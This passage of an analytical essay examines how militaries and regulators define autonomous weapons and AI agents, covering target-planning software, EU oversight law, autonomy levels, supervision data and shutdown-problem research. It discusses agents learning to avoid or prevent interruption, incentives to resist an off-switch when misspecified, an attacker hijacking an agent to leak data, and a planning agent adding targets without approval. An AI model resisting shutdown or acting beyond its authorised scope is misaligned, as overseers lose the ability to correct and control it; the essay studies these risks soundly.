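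This could create unplanned legal work, because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, obliges its parties to review new weapons, and they might now have to review equipment that is not a weapon. Türkiye, which is not a party, told the expert group that each state should conduct such reviews according to its own obligations, as a United Nations transcript records. The new wording still suits the planning agent better than the old, since it is hard to deny that the agent and its drones operate together, but it is less certain how far the wording extends.

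### When the system is activated

A Phalanx has a single switch, but at least five human acts could count as activating the planning agent. Technicians installed the software months earlier, an operator started it at the beginning of the campaign, the commander gave the order, the staff officer approved the list, and somebody launched the drones.

The choice matters because the definitions depend on whether a person intervenes *after* activation. If installing the software counts as activation, the commander's order is a later human intervention, and a government could argue that the agent never acts without one. If the order counts as activation, the 6 a.m. approval is an intervention that covers the 24 listed sites, but nothing covers the four new radars. The order is the better choice because it gave the agent its first task that could lead to an attack.

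But an order can remain in force for a long time. Suppose the commander had told the agent to keep the air defences down until further notice, and the agent revised its plan every 20 minutes. In three weeks it would make 1,512 revisions after a single activation, and any of them could add targets. During those weeks, refugees might move into the area, and a new commander who never gave the order might take over. Engineers might also update the software, so the program choosing the targets would no longer be exactly the one the commander activated.

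Ireland raised a similar concern in Geneva. Its delegate argued that the operator's assessment of a target degrades the longer a system operates in space and time. Ireland was worried about weapons sent after a target that a person had chosen, but the problem is worse for a standing order, because the commander never assessed any particular target.

Lawyers could treat every approval of a plan as a new activation and ask what the system has done since. That works in the example, where the agent has selected four targets by itself since 6 a.m. But a duty officer who pressed "continue" every morning without considering anything would also be activating the system anew each time. An approval should count as a new activation only if the officer saw the particular targets it covered, and a lawyer can't establish that from the design of the software alone.

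Software of this kind also gives people many chances to intervene in ways that don't affect its classification. The staff might reroute reconnaissance flights all day while the agent picks every target. A government could then claim that people intervene constantly, but its claim would be as weak as the one made by the owner of the remotely steered drone.

### Which step is the selection

Suppose three companies each supplied part of the planning agent's software. The first company's program ranks the sites, the second's assigns drones to them, and the third's runs on each drone and follows the resulting instructions, steering the drone and setting off the warhead. Each company can truthfully deny that its program both selects and engages targets, but when the programs are connected and run without human intervention, they do everything an autonomous weapon does.

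Under the directive, the targets on a ranked list are only potential targets if something else determines which ones to attack. Assigning a target to a drone normally counts as selecting it, because the attack then happens unless somebody stops it.

However, the step that determines the targets can change during the operation. At 6 a.m. the agent has 24 drones for 24 sites, so every site that was put on the list will be attacked. At 9 a.m. it has ten drones for 20 sites, including the four new radars, so the ranking determines which ten to attack. An investigator who always examined the same program would sometimes miss the one that determined the targets.

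It is more useful to ask whether a person acts after the particular targets are known and before the attack. The commander's order does not meet this test, because "air defences in this area" is a category, not a "specific group" as the Geneva text uses the term. The officer who approves the list does select the 24 sites. That approval would also satisfy a stricter wording that Bangladesh supported, "a group of specific targets", which was meant to ensure that a human has determined each member. But the officer did not select the four radars under any reading of either phrase.

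Responsibility is harder to settle. According to Just Security, if a drone swarm is sent after tanks that then scatter, it is unclear whether or how the commander who approved the original targets would bear command responsibility for an unlawful strike. In the present example, the officer approved 24 sites, but one of the "radars" the agent added might belong to an airport. The officer could say that it was not on the list, and the commander could say that nobody had mentioned it. The stronger case is against whoever set the agent to add targets without approval, possibly months earlier.

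### Two proposals for the Pentagon's definitions

The White House's order to update the directive prompted competing proposals in July 2026. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS want the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover any agent, "whether embodied in a munition or running as the software that commands one", that can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator once activated. They argue that the directive's test should apply to software that chooses targets because the test has always concerned the human's role, although officials still apply it to things that fly.

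Under their definition, the planning agent would itself be an autonomous weapon. Senior officials would examine how it builds lists and replans, which reviewing each type of drone would not cover.

Bondar and Mande find support in the White House memorandum, which treats AI as a stack of layers and requires AI systems themselves to be controllable. They go too far in saying that a definition limited to munitions would leave command software outside the memorandum's system of assurance and accountability, because the White House applied the requirement to all AI technologies that the national security agencies adopt, weapons or not. But command software is not subject to the directive's senior review or its rules on testing weapons, which is reason enough to take their proposal seriously.

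Just Security argues that the directive needs tighter terms but no overhaul. It says the Pentagon should explain how narrow a "specific target group" must be and which category each system belongs in for a given operational context, because companies will otherwise describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. The article acknowledges that autonomy may come to lie more in a network of connected platforms than in any one weapon, which could make definitions built around the weapon system harder to apply, but it proposes no new boundary.

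A stricter definition of a target group would confirm that the officer had not selected the four radars, but it would not determine whether the planning agent is part of a weapon. The CSIS definition covers that question and does not cover target groups, so the Pentagon could adopt both.

The main objection to the CSIS proposal is that it would cover ordinary command software. Bondar and Mande invite this objection by adding that the directive would then cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction, which is much broader than their definition. A program that schedules fuel deliveries can lead to a kill, because the refueled aircraft may drop bombs.

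The number of agents makes this a practical problem. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that the Pentagon's general AI platform had deployed more than 60,000 agents. Their work includes searching federal law and giving guidance on the law of armed conflict. If 1% of those agents fell under the directive, senior officials would have to make 1,200 decisions, two for each agent, one before development and one before fielding. Later updates could require more.

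The word "capable" in the formal definition is also hard to apply to general-purpose agents. A missile can't search for targets by itself unless engineers have built it a suitable seeker, but an agent that drafts memos can command drones if an administrator gives it the necessary permissions. Almost any advanced agent is an autonomous weapon if the definition counts what it could do with the right permissions. If only current permissions count, an agent can become an autonomous weapon in minutes, without any new engineering for officials to review.

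A narrower boundary would avoid most of these problems. A program would count as part of a weapon system if its output determines what a weapon attacks, with no human act in between. The planning agent would count whenever drones obey its assignments directly, and so would a ranking program whose list goes straight to the program that assigns drones. A fuel scheduler or a digital map would not. Senior review would start when somebody proposed to give a program authority over weapons, a definite event that an auditor can find in the records. This boundary leaves out software whose proposals all go to a person, so the separate rules on decision support would still have to deal with a reviewer who approves everything. Some sensors would be hard to classify, such as a camera that labels vehicles as tanks before it passes on the picture.

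### Agents that control no weapon

The directive excludes cyber capabilities and non-weapon systems. To see what this leaves out, suppose the planning agent loses its authority over the drones. It still picks targets but can only send a list of them.

If the list goes to an officer who decides what to attack, the agent is a decision-support system. But if it goes to an artillery unit's fire-control program that automatically accepts lists from headquarters, the guns fire at whatever the agent has named. Neither program is an autonomous weapon by itself, because the agent doesn't control a weapon and the fire-control program doesn't choose targets. The directive does not cover the agent at all. Connecting the two programs creates an autonomous weapon, and it may be nobody's job to notice that this has happened. It could happen without anyone planning it, if one office bought the agent, another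 bought the fire-control program, and a third connected them to save time. The narrower boundary would cover this case, because no human acts between the agent's list and the guns.

When an agent picks its method of attack after activation, its choice determines which rules govern the attack. Suppose it can silence a radar by sending a drone, jamming it or breaking into its computers. The directive requires senior review for the drone, exempts jamming from that review as non-kinetic force against equipment, and doesn't cover the break-in because it excludes cyber operations.

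An agent with all of these methods would need senior review because of the drones, but the directive would give reviewers no reason to examine the intrusions. A developer could avoid the review by removing the drones. The remaining agent might still do serious harm, for example by cutting power to a radar and to a hospital on the same line. Cyber operations have their own approval procedures and are subject to the law of war, but those procedures may not require anyone to check whether a machine picks the target, which is the directive's central question.

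Excluded agents remain subject to the memorandum's general requirements and to the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, which encourage monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300, some at an early stage, are too few to estimate how common this is. But monitoring after deployment is the most important safeguard for an agent that runs for weeks. The tenets come from a memo and are not binding instructions, and the office that teaches them had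 filled three of its ten authorised posts by February.

### Systems in use and planned in 2026

The American programme closest to the planning agent is Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced in June 2026. In the Department of War's press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials said that AI agents would continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. Palantir, the company behind Maven, supplies part of the software. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, adds that the agents are meant to recommend courses of action and speed up work that now requires manual coordination between systems and teams.

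The department stated that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". If that is accurate, the software covers the early stages of the example, up to a proposed list or plan, and a commander then decides what to do. The announcement gave no evidence about that decision, such as how many options commanders receive, what they see of each target or how often they reject a proposal. The department promised rigorous testing in the announcement but reported no results.

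Officials have not always described the rules accurately. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said that Directive 3000.09 "maintains" that a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities, but the directive contains no such statement. This is a reason to ask for evidence about Agent Network, though it does not suggest that the network strikes anything by itself.

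In his testimony, Stanley mentioned two related efforts. One is an "Agentic Warfighting" initiative with US European Command, which he described only as using AI for better decisions and automated processes. The other is Swarm Forge, a drone swarm in testing that he called semi-autonomous. Under the directive, that term would mean operators select the swarm's targets, but he did not explain how they do so. He also credited Maven and a companion data platform with cutting targeting timelines in the war with Iran from days to seconds, though this figure does not measure how carefully anyone checked the targets.

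Ukraine's Delta has a much longer record in combat. CSIS traces it to 2016, when volunteers made a digital map to help soldiers in the Donbas see what was in front of them. It gradually gained applications to keep drones out of each other's way, identify friendly forces, analyse live video with AI and send secure messages. It now takes in data from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians who report sightings through a chatbot. Dan Driscoll, the US Army secretary, told senators that it joins every drone, sensor and shooting platform in a single network. He was contrasting it with fragmented American systems, and may have overstated how unified it is.

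CSIS presents Delta as proof that software directing many weapons is already in the field. The evidence supports that claim but does not show that the software chooses the targets. CSIS reports that a typical strike still has a pilot for each drone and a commander who decides whether to attack. Bondar and Mande expect such software to take over decisions across the whole kill chain "eventually". Delta is therefore a good test of how a wide definition would work. No one would have called the 2016 map a weapon, and none of the later additions obviously turned it into one. Under the narrower boundary, Delta would become part of a weapon system once it could assign a target to a drone without waiting for a person.

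Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*), but it does not exist yet. It would join the 11 existing combatant commands, with a four-star commander and some of the powers of an armed service. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that requires the Pentagon to choose a commander by 7 January and the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The mission statement quoted in that article does not mention human judgement or who selects targets.

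Bondar and Mande hoped that such a command would build a common software layer to direct all American drones. If it does, its staff may be the first to decide whether that software counts as a weapon, since the directive does not require the senior reviewers to confirm that a system is exempt.

Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts about whether Congress would support the command in the annual defence bill. The National Law Review calls the command a concept, but notes that the president can establish it under existing law, though its special budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. The Army has plans that do not depend on the outcome. On 1 October its acting secretary ordered faster work on "autonomous fires", unmanned combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems, for fielding by fiscal year 2028. "Fires"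 in military usage means artillery, missiles and similar weapons. The published summary does not specify whether a person or a program will choose their targets.

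## Civilian AI agents and the power to interrupt them

Lawmakers and researchers apply the same tests to civilian AI as governments do to weapons, but for different purposes. The US directive and the Geneva text use the need test to decide which weapons count as autonomous. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to override certain systems, however much those systems do alone. Researchers who grade AI agents mostly start from the need test and divide it into levels based on how much an agent relies on its user.

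### The stop button in European law

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, and a system falls into that class mainly because of what people use it for. A program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk even if a recruiter reads every CV, while an agent that rewrites a company's website overnight generally is not. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

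- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias;
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

The last two items turn the override test into a legal duty. Disregarding an output is a veto, and pressing the button is a halt. Reversing an output is a further power. It is of little use with weapons, because nobody can reverse a missile strike, but an employer can withdraw a rejection letter, at least if somebody notices the mistake before another applicant gets the job.

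Unlike the American directive's definition of a supervised weapon, Article 14 sets no standard for timing, so a European provider does not have to show that anyone could press the stop button in time. A court might still read a time limit into the article, because oversight would hardly be effective if the button could only ever be pressed too late. The duties also apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". Providers have to build oversight measures into the system only when that is technically feasible, and may leave other measures to the organisation that uses the system.

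In one case the Act requires human approval as well as the power to override. Nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But where this rule would be disproportionate under EU or national law, it does not apply to police, border, migration or asylum authorities, whose mistakes could do the most harm to a wrongly identified person.

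No provider has to comply with Article 14 yet. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU law already regulates. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their designs change significantly, according to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. The regulation mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the bodies that will certify high-risk systems, as an example of emerging technologies that no other code covers.

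The Act does not apply to AI marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* sets out. European law will therefore require a way to halt a program that ranks job applicants but not one that ranks military targets. The exclusion depends on use, so a company that sold the same planning software to an army and a hospital could claim the exclusion only for the army's use.

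### Levels of agent autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents in five levels by the role left to the user. It illustrates every level with one agent, keeping the model, tools and task the same. The task is to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does alone | What the user can do |
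|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches, and summarises reports on request | Plan and direct the whole job |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the work | Edit the plan, or take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking for advice and preferences | Pause it and request changes, but not necessarily take over |
| 4 | Approver | Everything except blocked steps and actions that need consent | Approve or reject those actions, and supply passwords |
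| 5 | Observer | Everything | Read the logs, or press an emergency off-switch |

A level 5 agent meets the need test because it finishes the report even if the user does nothing. Whether a level 4 agent meets it depends on the job. The agent can finish alone if it runs into no obstacles and takes no action that needs consent, but it needs a person as soon as a website requires a password.

Even a level 5 agent has an off-switch, so the top of the scale is roughly equivalent to the Phalanx in automatic mode. Other scales go further. One in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, reserves its top level for a system that can perform all tasks "without oversight or control". Like the French weapons definition, this blurs the difference between needing no supervision and having none. The scale also measures two things, since its lowest levels differ in how many kinds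 of task a system can automate and its top level depends partly on whether anyone controls the system.

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from *agency*, by which they mean an agent's capacity to carry out intentional actions. Agency depends partly on the agent's tools. A program that runs all day without supervision is highly autonomous, even if it has little agency because it can use only a calculator. An agent with access to a company's email and bank account has a lot of agency, but little autonomy if it asks for approval before every step. A company could therefore reduce the risk by taking away some of the agent's tools or making it ask more often.

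The user in this scheme does not have to be human. When one agent gives a task to another, the first agent is the second's user and may approve its actions. A level 4 agent could therefore get approval for every risky action without involving a person. The American directive rules this out for weapons by defining an operator as a person, and civilian rules that use the levels would need a similar clause.

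Developers could use the levels to obtain what Feng and colleagues call an autonomy certificate. An outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate, given its tools and surroundings. Adding a new tool would invalidate the certificate until the developer renewed it. To find an agent's level, testers would first let it work alone, then increase the user's involvement step by step until the agent succeeded. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that organisations build for their own use, adopts the five levels and calls for more rigorous controls at the higher ones.

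A certificate is most useful if the developer decides how autonomous the agent is, and Feng and colleagues describe autonomy as a design decision. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) disputes this, based on how people use Anthropic's products. It concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how much an agent does alone, so tests before release cannot fully describe its autonomy. For example, a user can make a coding agent more autonomous in seconds by turning on automatic approval. The disagreement resembles the one over the Altius drone, whose autonomy depends partly on which tasks its operator hands over to it. A certificate could still set a maximum level of autonomy if the developer prevented users from exceeding it.

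### The case against fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank AI agents by what the model controls in the surrounding software. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between two paths, picks a tool and its inputs, or decides whether the program should continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. The paper calls an agent fully autonomous if it can write and execute its own code "beyond predefined constraints".

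They argue that each level transfers some control from people to the system, and that the risks to people grow as it does. For example, an attacker might hijack an agent and instruct it to send out confidential information, then use that information to damage the user's finances or reputation and to find further victims. People who trust an unsafe system make this worse by giving it more access. At the top level, a system with complete freedom to write and run code could override human control altogether. They conclude that developers should stop short of that level and build semi-autonomous agents, which keep some human control.

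The point about overriding control matters most for the tests. Letting a ship's gun select its own targets gives it no power over its off switch, so the need test and the override test are independent for the gun. They may not be independent for software if an agent's freedom to work without people also gives it power over the means of stopping it.

The premise that risk grows with autonomy has weaker support. Mitchell and colleagues base it on a review of products, marketing and earlier research, not on a count of accidents at each level. They acknowledge that for some values, more autonomy brings benefits as well as risks. Feng and colleagues suggest that an agent with no user involvement might be justified when the material is too complex for the user to follow, since the user may introduce errors the agent would have avoided, or when the agent runs in a closed test environment, where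 it cannot affect the outside world.

It is also unclear which agents the argument covers. Ordinary coding agents write and run new code, which puts them at the top of the scale. But many can reach only certain files and networks, so they do not fit the definition. If those limits matter most, the proposal is more a demand for constraints that the agent cannot remove than a ban on a kind of agent. The AI Act has a similar idea in one of its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles. Under the recital, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee built-in constraints that the system cannot override.

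### How people supervise agents

The best public data on how people supervise AI agents come from Anthropic, which analysed millions of interactions with its models. Much of the evidence concerns Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default it asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it act without asking.

Experienced users more often let the agent act with full automatic approval, and they also interrupt it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share had risen to more than 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, where a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping, while more experienced users interrupted in about 9%. Many users therefore move from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when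 they see a need (on the loop).

Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent. That is plausible, but people interrupt for many reasons. The most common, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In 17% the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. Above all, the data do not include the harmful actions that users failed to stop, so they cannot show how often users should have intervened.

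People were less involved in more complex tasks. On Anthropic's general service for developers, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the data sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. If a task has 200 steps and each takes 10 seconds to review, the user spends 33 minutes on approvals, most of them for harmless actions such as opening a file.

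Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. As with military targets, a high approval rate proves little by itself. But the programmer Willison wrote in August 2026 that "confirmation fatigue is real." Willison preferred Anthropic's auto mode, in which software decides whether an action may go ahead, to constant requests for approval, but noted that it would not have prevented the action in 11% of the cases under discussion.

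Anthropic recommends that governments ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action. The company sells agents and would benefit from such a policy, but the advice fits the evidence on overloaded supervisors. Article 14 mostly takes the same approach. Except for biometric identification, it requires that people be able to intervene, not that they approve each output. Oversight is unusually easy for programmers, who can run the code and see whether it works, but someone who supervises an agent doing legal or medical work may need nearly as much effort to check an answer as to produce it.

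### How long agents work alone

Claude Code usually works unattended for only a short time, with a median turn of about 45 seconds. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, then fell slightly. The rise was steady across Anthropic's model releases, which suggests that it came partly from users becoming more willing to leave the agent alone.

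Agents can complete much longer tasks than those times suggest. The research group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model current in early 2026, succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. By December 2026, the strongest agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Anthropic's figures on turn length are probably out of date, and people may now leave agents alone for much longer.

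METR's figures measure how long a person would need to do the work, while Anthropic's measure how long the agent actually runs. If an agent does five hours of human work in 40 minutes, a supervisor following along in real time has 40 minutes to understand it.

### Why many steps make intervention harder

Suppose a company asks an agent to move 12,000 customers from an old billing system to a new one. The agent copies the customers' details, imports their unpaid invoices, switches on automatic payments and then closes the old accounts. Each step is reasonable by itself, and a supervisor who reviewed them one at a time might approve them all. But the old system keeps collecting payments until the accounts close, so customers whose invoices are in both systems pay twice. The mistake is in the order of the steps, so a supervisor would have to review them together to catch it.

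Suppose the supervisor notices the first complaint and presses stop after the agent has moved 5,000 customers. The button prevents further transfers, but it doesn't refund anyone or recall letters already sent. Stopping also leaves some customers in one system, some in the other and perhaps a few in both, and staff who restart either program may charge people again. Finishing the transfer, or carefully undoing it, could do less damage. Article 14's requirement of a halt "in a safe state" reflects this problem, but this task may have no safe state partway through.

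Anthropic found that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its developer service appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share of long tasks that include at least one such action could be much larger. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a task of 200 actions would contain 1.6 on average, and about 80% of such tasks would contain at least one. The actual spread is certainly uneven, since an agent that only edits test code may take none and one that answers customers may take dozens.

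A similar calculation applies to errors. Suppose an agent makes an error at 0.5% of its steps, and its supervisor or some automatic check catches 80% of errors in time. The chance that a given step produces an uncaught error is 0.005 × 0.2, or 0.001. The chance that none of 200 steps does so is 0.999 multiplied by itself 200 times, which is about 0.82. The chance of at least one uncaught error is therefore:

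1 − (1 − 0.005 × 0.2)^200 ≈ 18%

The table gives the same chance for other numbers of steps and other rates of catching errors.

| Steps | No errors caught | 80% caught | 95% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 200 | 63% | 18% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 63% | 22% |

The checks would have to catch 99% of errors to bring the risk in a 200-step task down to 1%. A supervisor's record can therefore look excellent on single steps even when a large share of long tasks still go wrong.

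The calculation makes two assumptions that are not quite true: that an error at one step does not affect the chance of an error at the next, and that the chance of catching an error never changes. An agent that misunderstands its instructions tends to repeat the mistake. For the same average error rate, this concentrates the errors in fewer tasks, so more tasks finish without any, but those that fail do so badly. Feng and colleagues warn that simple errors can also compound as later steps build on an early mistake.

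Supervisors may also grow less attentive. If the supervisor in the example catches 80% of errors in the first 100 steps but only 20% in the last 100, the chance of missing at least one error rises from 18% to 39%. But many errors do no harm, and an agent may find and correct its own. The 18% figure illustrates how small risks add up and is not an estimate for any real agent.

### Safely interruptible agents

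A stop button also works only if the system complies with it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the *shutdown problem* as designing an agent that people can safely turn off, that doesn't try to prevent or cause its own shutdown, and that otherwise does its job well. The last condition rules out an agent that does nothing. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) distinguishes three approaches: making an agent indifferent to shutdown, making it behave as if shutdown will never happen, and making it uncertain about its own goal.

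*Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper by Orseau and Armstrong from Google DeepMind and Oxford University, studies agents that use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to prefer actions that bring higher numerical rewards. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it receives nothing. The average reward for going outside is therefore about 0.5, less than for sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wanted it to fetch boxes and interrupted it only to keep it dry.

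Staying indoors is harmless, but the same kind of learning could lead an agent to avoid situations where people interrupt it, or to prevent the interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong propose to stop treating an interruption as part of the task. When someone presses the button, the agent temporarily follows different instructions, such as "stop moving", as if it had chosen them itself. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns to act as well as it would if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

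Whether an agent is safely interruptible depends on how it learns. *Q-learning*, a standard method, estimates an action's value as if the agent will make the best available choice at the next step. A forced stop at that step therefore does not lower the estimate, and Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions. *Sarsa*, another method, uses the action the agent actually takes next, even a forced one, so interruptions distort what the agent learns. Orseau and Armstrong show that a simple change to Sarsa removes this problem.

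Under one of the conditions, the button can fail at first and becomes more reliable over time, which is awkward for a safety device. The proofs allow this because an agent that is always interrupted in some situation never learns what would have happened without the interruption. Under one schedule that satisfies the conditions, a press fails one time in 10 on the agent's hundredth visit to a situation and one time in 100 on its ten-thousandth. A designer could avoid these failures by training the agent first and adding the button afterwards, but only if the agent then stopped learning.

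The theory also assumes that the designers specified the right rewards, so it covers interruptions that disturb a well-designed agent, not ones that correct a badly designed one. An agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it also has no reason to keep its work in a state where it can safely be stopped. In the billing example, a safely interruptible agent would let the supervisor stop it, but it would not take precautions against being stopped while customers were in both systems.

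### The off-switch game

The third approach gives the agent a reason to want human correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that aims to do what a human wants but is unsure what that is. The agent is considering an action worth U to the human. Only the human knows U, which can be negative. The agent can act at once, before the human can stop it; switch itself off; or propose the action and wait for the human to decide. The table shows what each combination is worth to the human, and therefore to the agent.

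| Agent's move | Human presses the switch | Human lets it continue |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the action and wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits for the human to decide, a rational human will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth an average of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The agent does best by leaving the switch alone, because the human's decision gives it information it lacks.

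Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the human decides rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. An agent that is certain of U is indifferent to waiting if the human is perfectly rational, and prefers not to wait if the human might make a mistake.

Real people make mistakes, but if the human in the example chooses wrongly 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5 and is still the best option. The agent would stop waiting only if the human were wrong more than 40% of the time, which is how often the agent would be wrong if it acted alone. But an agent that is 95% sure the action is good will wait only for a human who is wrong less than 5% of the time. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer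 the toddler an off-switch.

For an agent whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve, they derive a formula for how much better waiting is than the best alternative:

advantage of waiting = σ² × S − |μ| × C

Here μ is the agent's best estimate of U, and σ² measures how uncertain that estimate is. S measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the true value of the action, and C is the probability that the human overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is the benefit of learning from someone who knows the action's value better than the agent does. The second is what the agent would lose if the human's decisions were random. The agent has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain and when the human's decision depends more strongly on the action's true value.

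Designers cannot simply make the agent as uncertain as possible, because an agent that is less sure than its evidence justifies will propose poor actions or wait unnecessarily. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the resulting loss grows with the number of actions available to the agent. Agents that work through hundreds of different steps, like the one in the billing example, are therefore among the hardest to make both deferential and useful.

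### Objections to relying on uncertainty

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raises the main objection, that the incentive to accept shutdown disappears if programmers misdescribe what the human might want. Suppose they overlook the possibility of harm, so the agent believes an action is worth either 5 or 10 when it is really worth −10. The agent is still uncertain, but no value it considers possible would justify switching it off. It expects the human to press the switch only by mistake, so it has a reason to act at once. The guarantee therefore fails when the agent is wrong about what people want, which is when they most need the switch.

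Carey would prefer systems whose obedience to shutdown commands depends on weaker assumptions, such as the correct working of one small module that engineers have verified. The off-switch result holds only if the agent's whole set of beliefs about human wishes is roughly right. Supporters can reply that an agent's uncertainty should be broad enough to include the possibility of harm. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports part of that reply by proving that, if the human is less than fully rational, an agent will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty isn't enough to guarantee this, and Carey's point is that it can be the wrong kind. The dispute is over whether designers can ever be confident that they have left out nothing important, which seems doubtful for an agent that does many kinds of work.

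The model also assumes that the human's decision is the agent's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other ways to learn what the human wants might have less reason to defer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds a finding by Milli and colleagues that, when people are not perfectly rational, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that obeys literally. This finding supports giving up some obedience for better results, but the argument depends on how well the agent knows those preferences.

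*Human Control* (2023) proves that a similar agent shuts down when it should if four conditions hold. One is that the human never requests shutdown when it isn't needed, and another is that the agent knows what the human has observed. These two conditions often fail. A supervisor may press stop because of a false alarm, or because of a phone call the agent doesn't know about.

Today's commercial agents do not calculate the value of waiting in this way, but some, including Anthropic's Claude, are trained to stop and ask when they are unsure. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of the times it stopped, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and only 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic cautions that the agent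 may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments. An agent that is confident and wrong will not ask, so users still have to notice those mistakes themselves.

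## Limits set in advance as a substitute for intervention

An agent that stops to ask depends on somebody answering in time. When nobody can, people can still control the system by deciding beforehand what it may do. For example, an officer who has no way to recall a drone can set it, before launch, to search one valley for one hour and attack at most two vehicles. If those limits hold, they restrict how much harm the drone can do, even if it makes a mistake that nobody notices.

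The December 2025 draft from the Geneva talks of the GGE on LAWS included measures to limit the types of target a weapon may attack, how long and over what area it operates, and how many engagements it carries out. Other measures covered changes to the weapon's mission and ways to deactivate it. Human Rights Watch's statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reported that these measures were still in the draft at the start of September 2026 and urged states to keep them.

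### How the limits reduce harm

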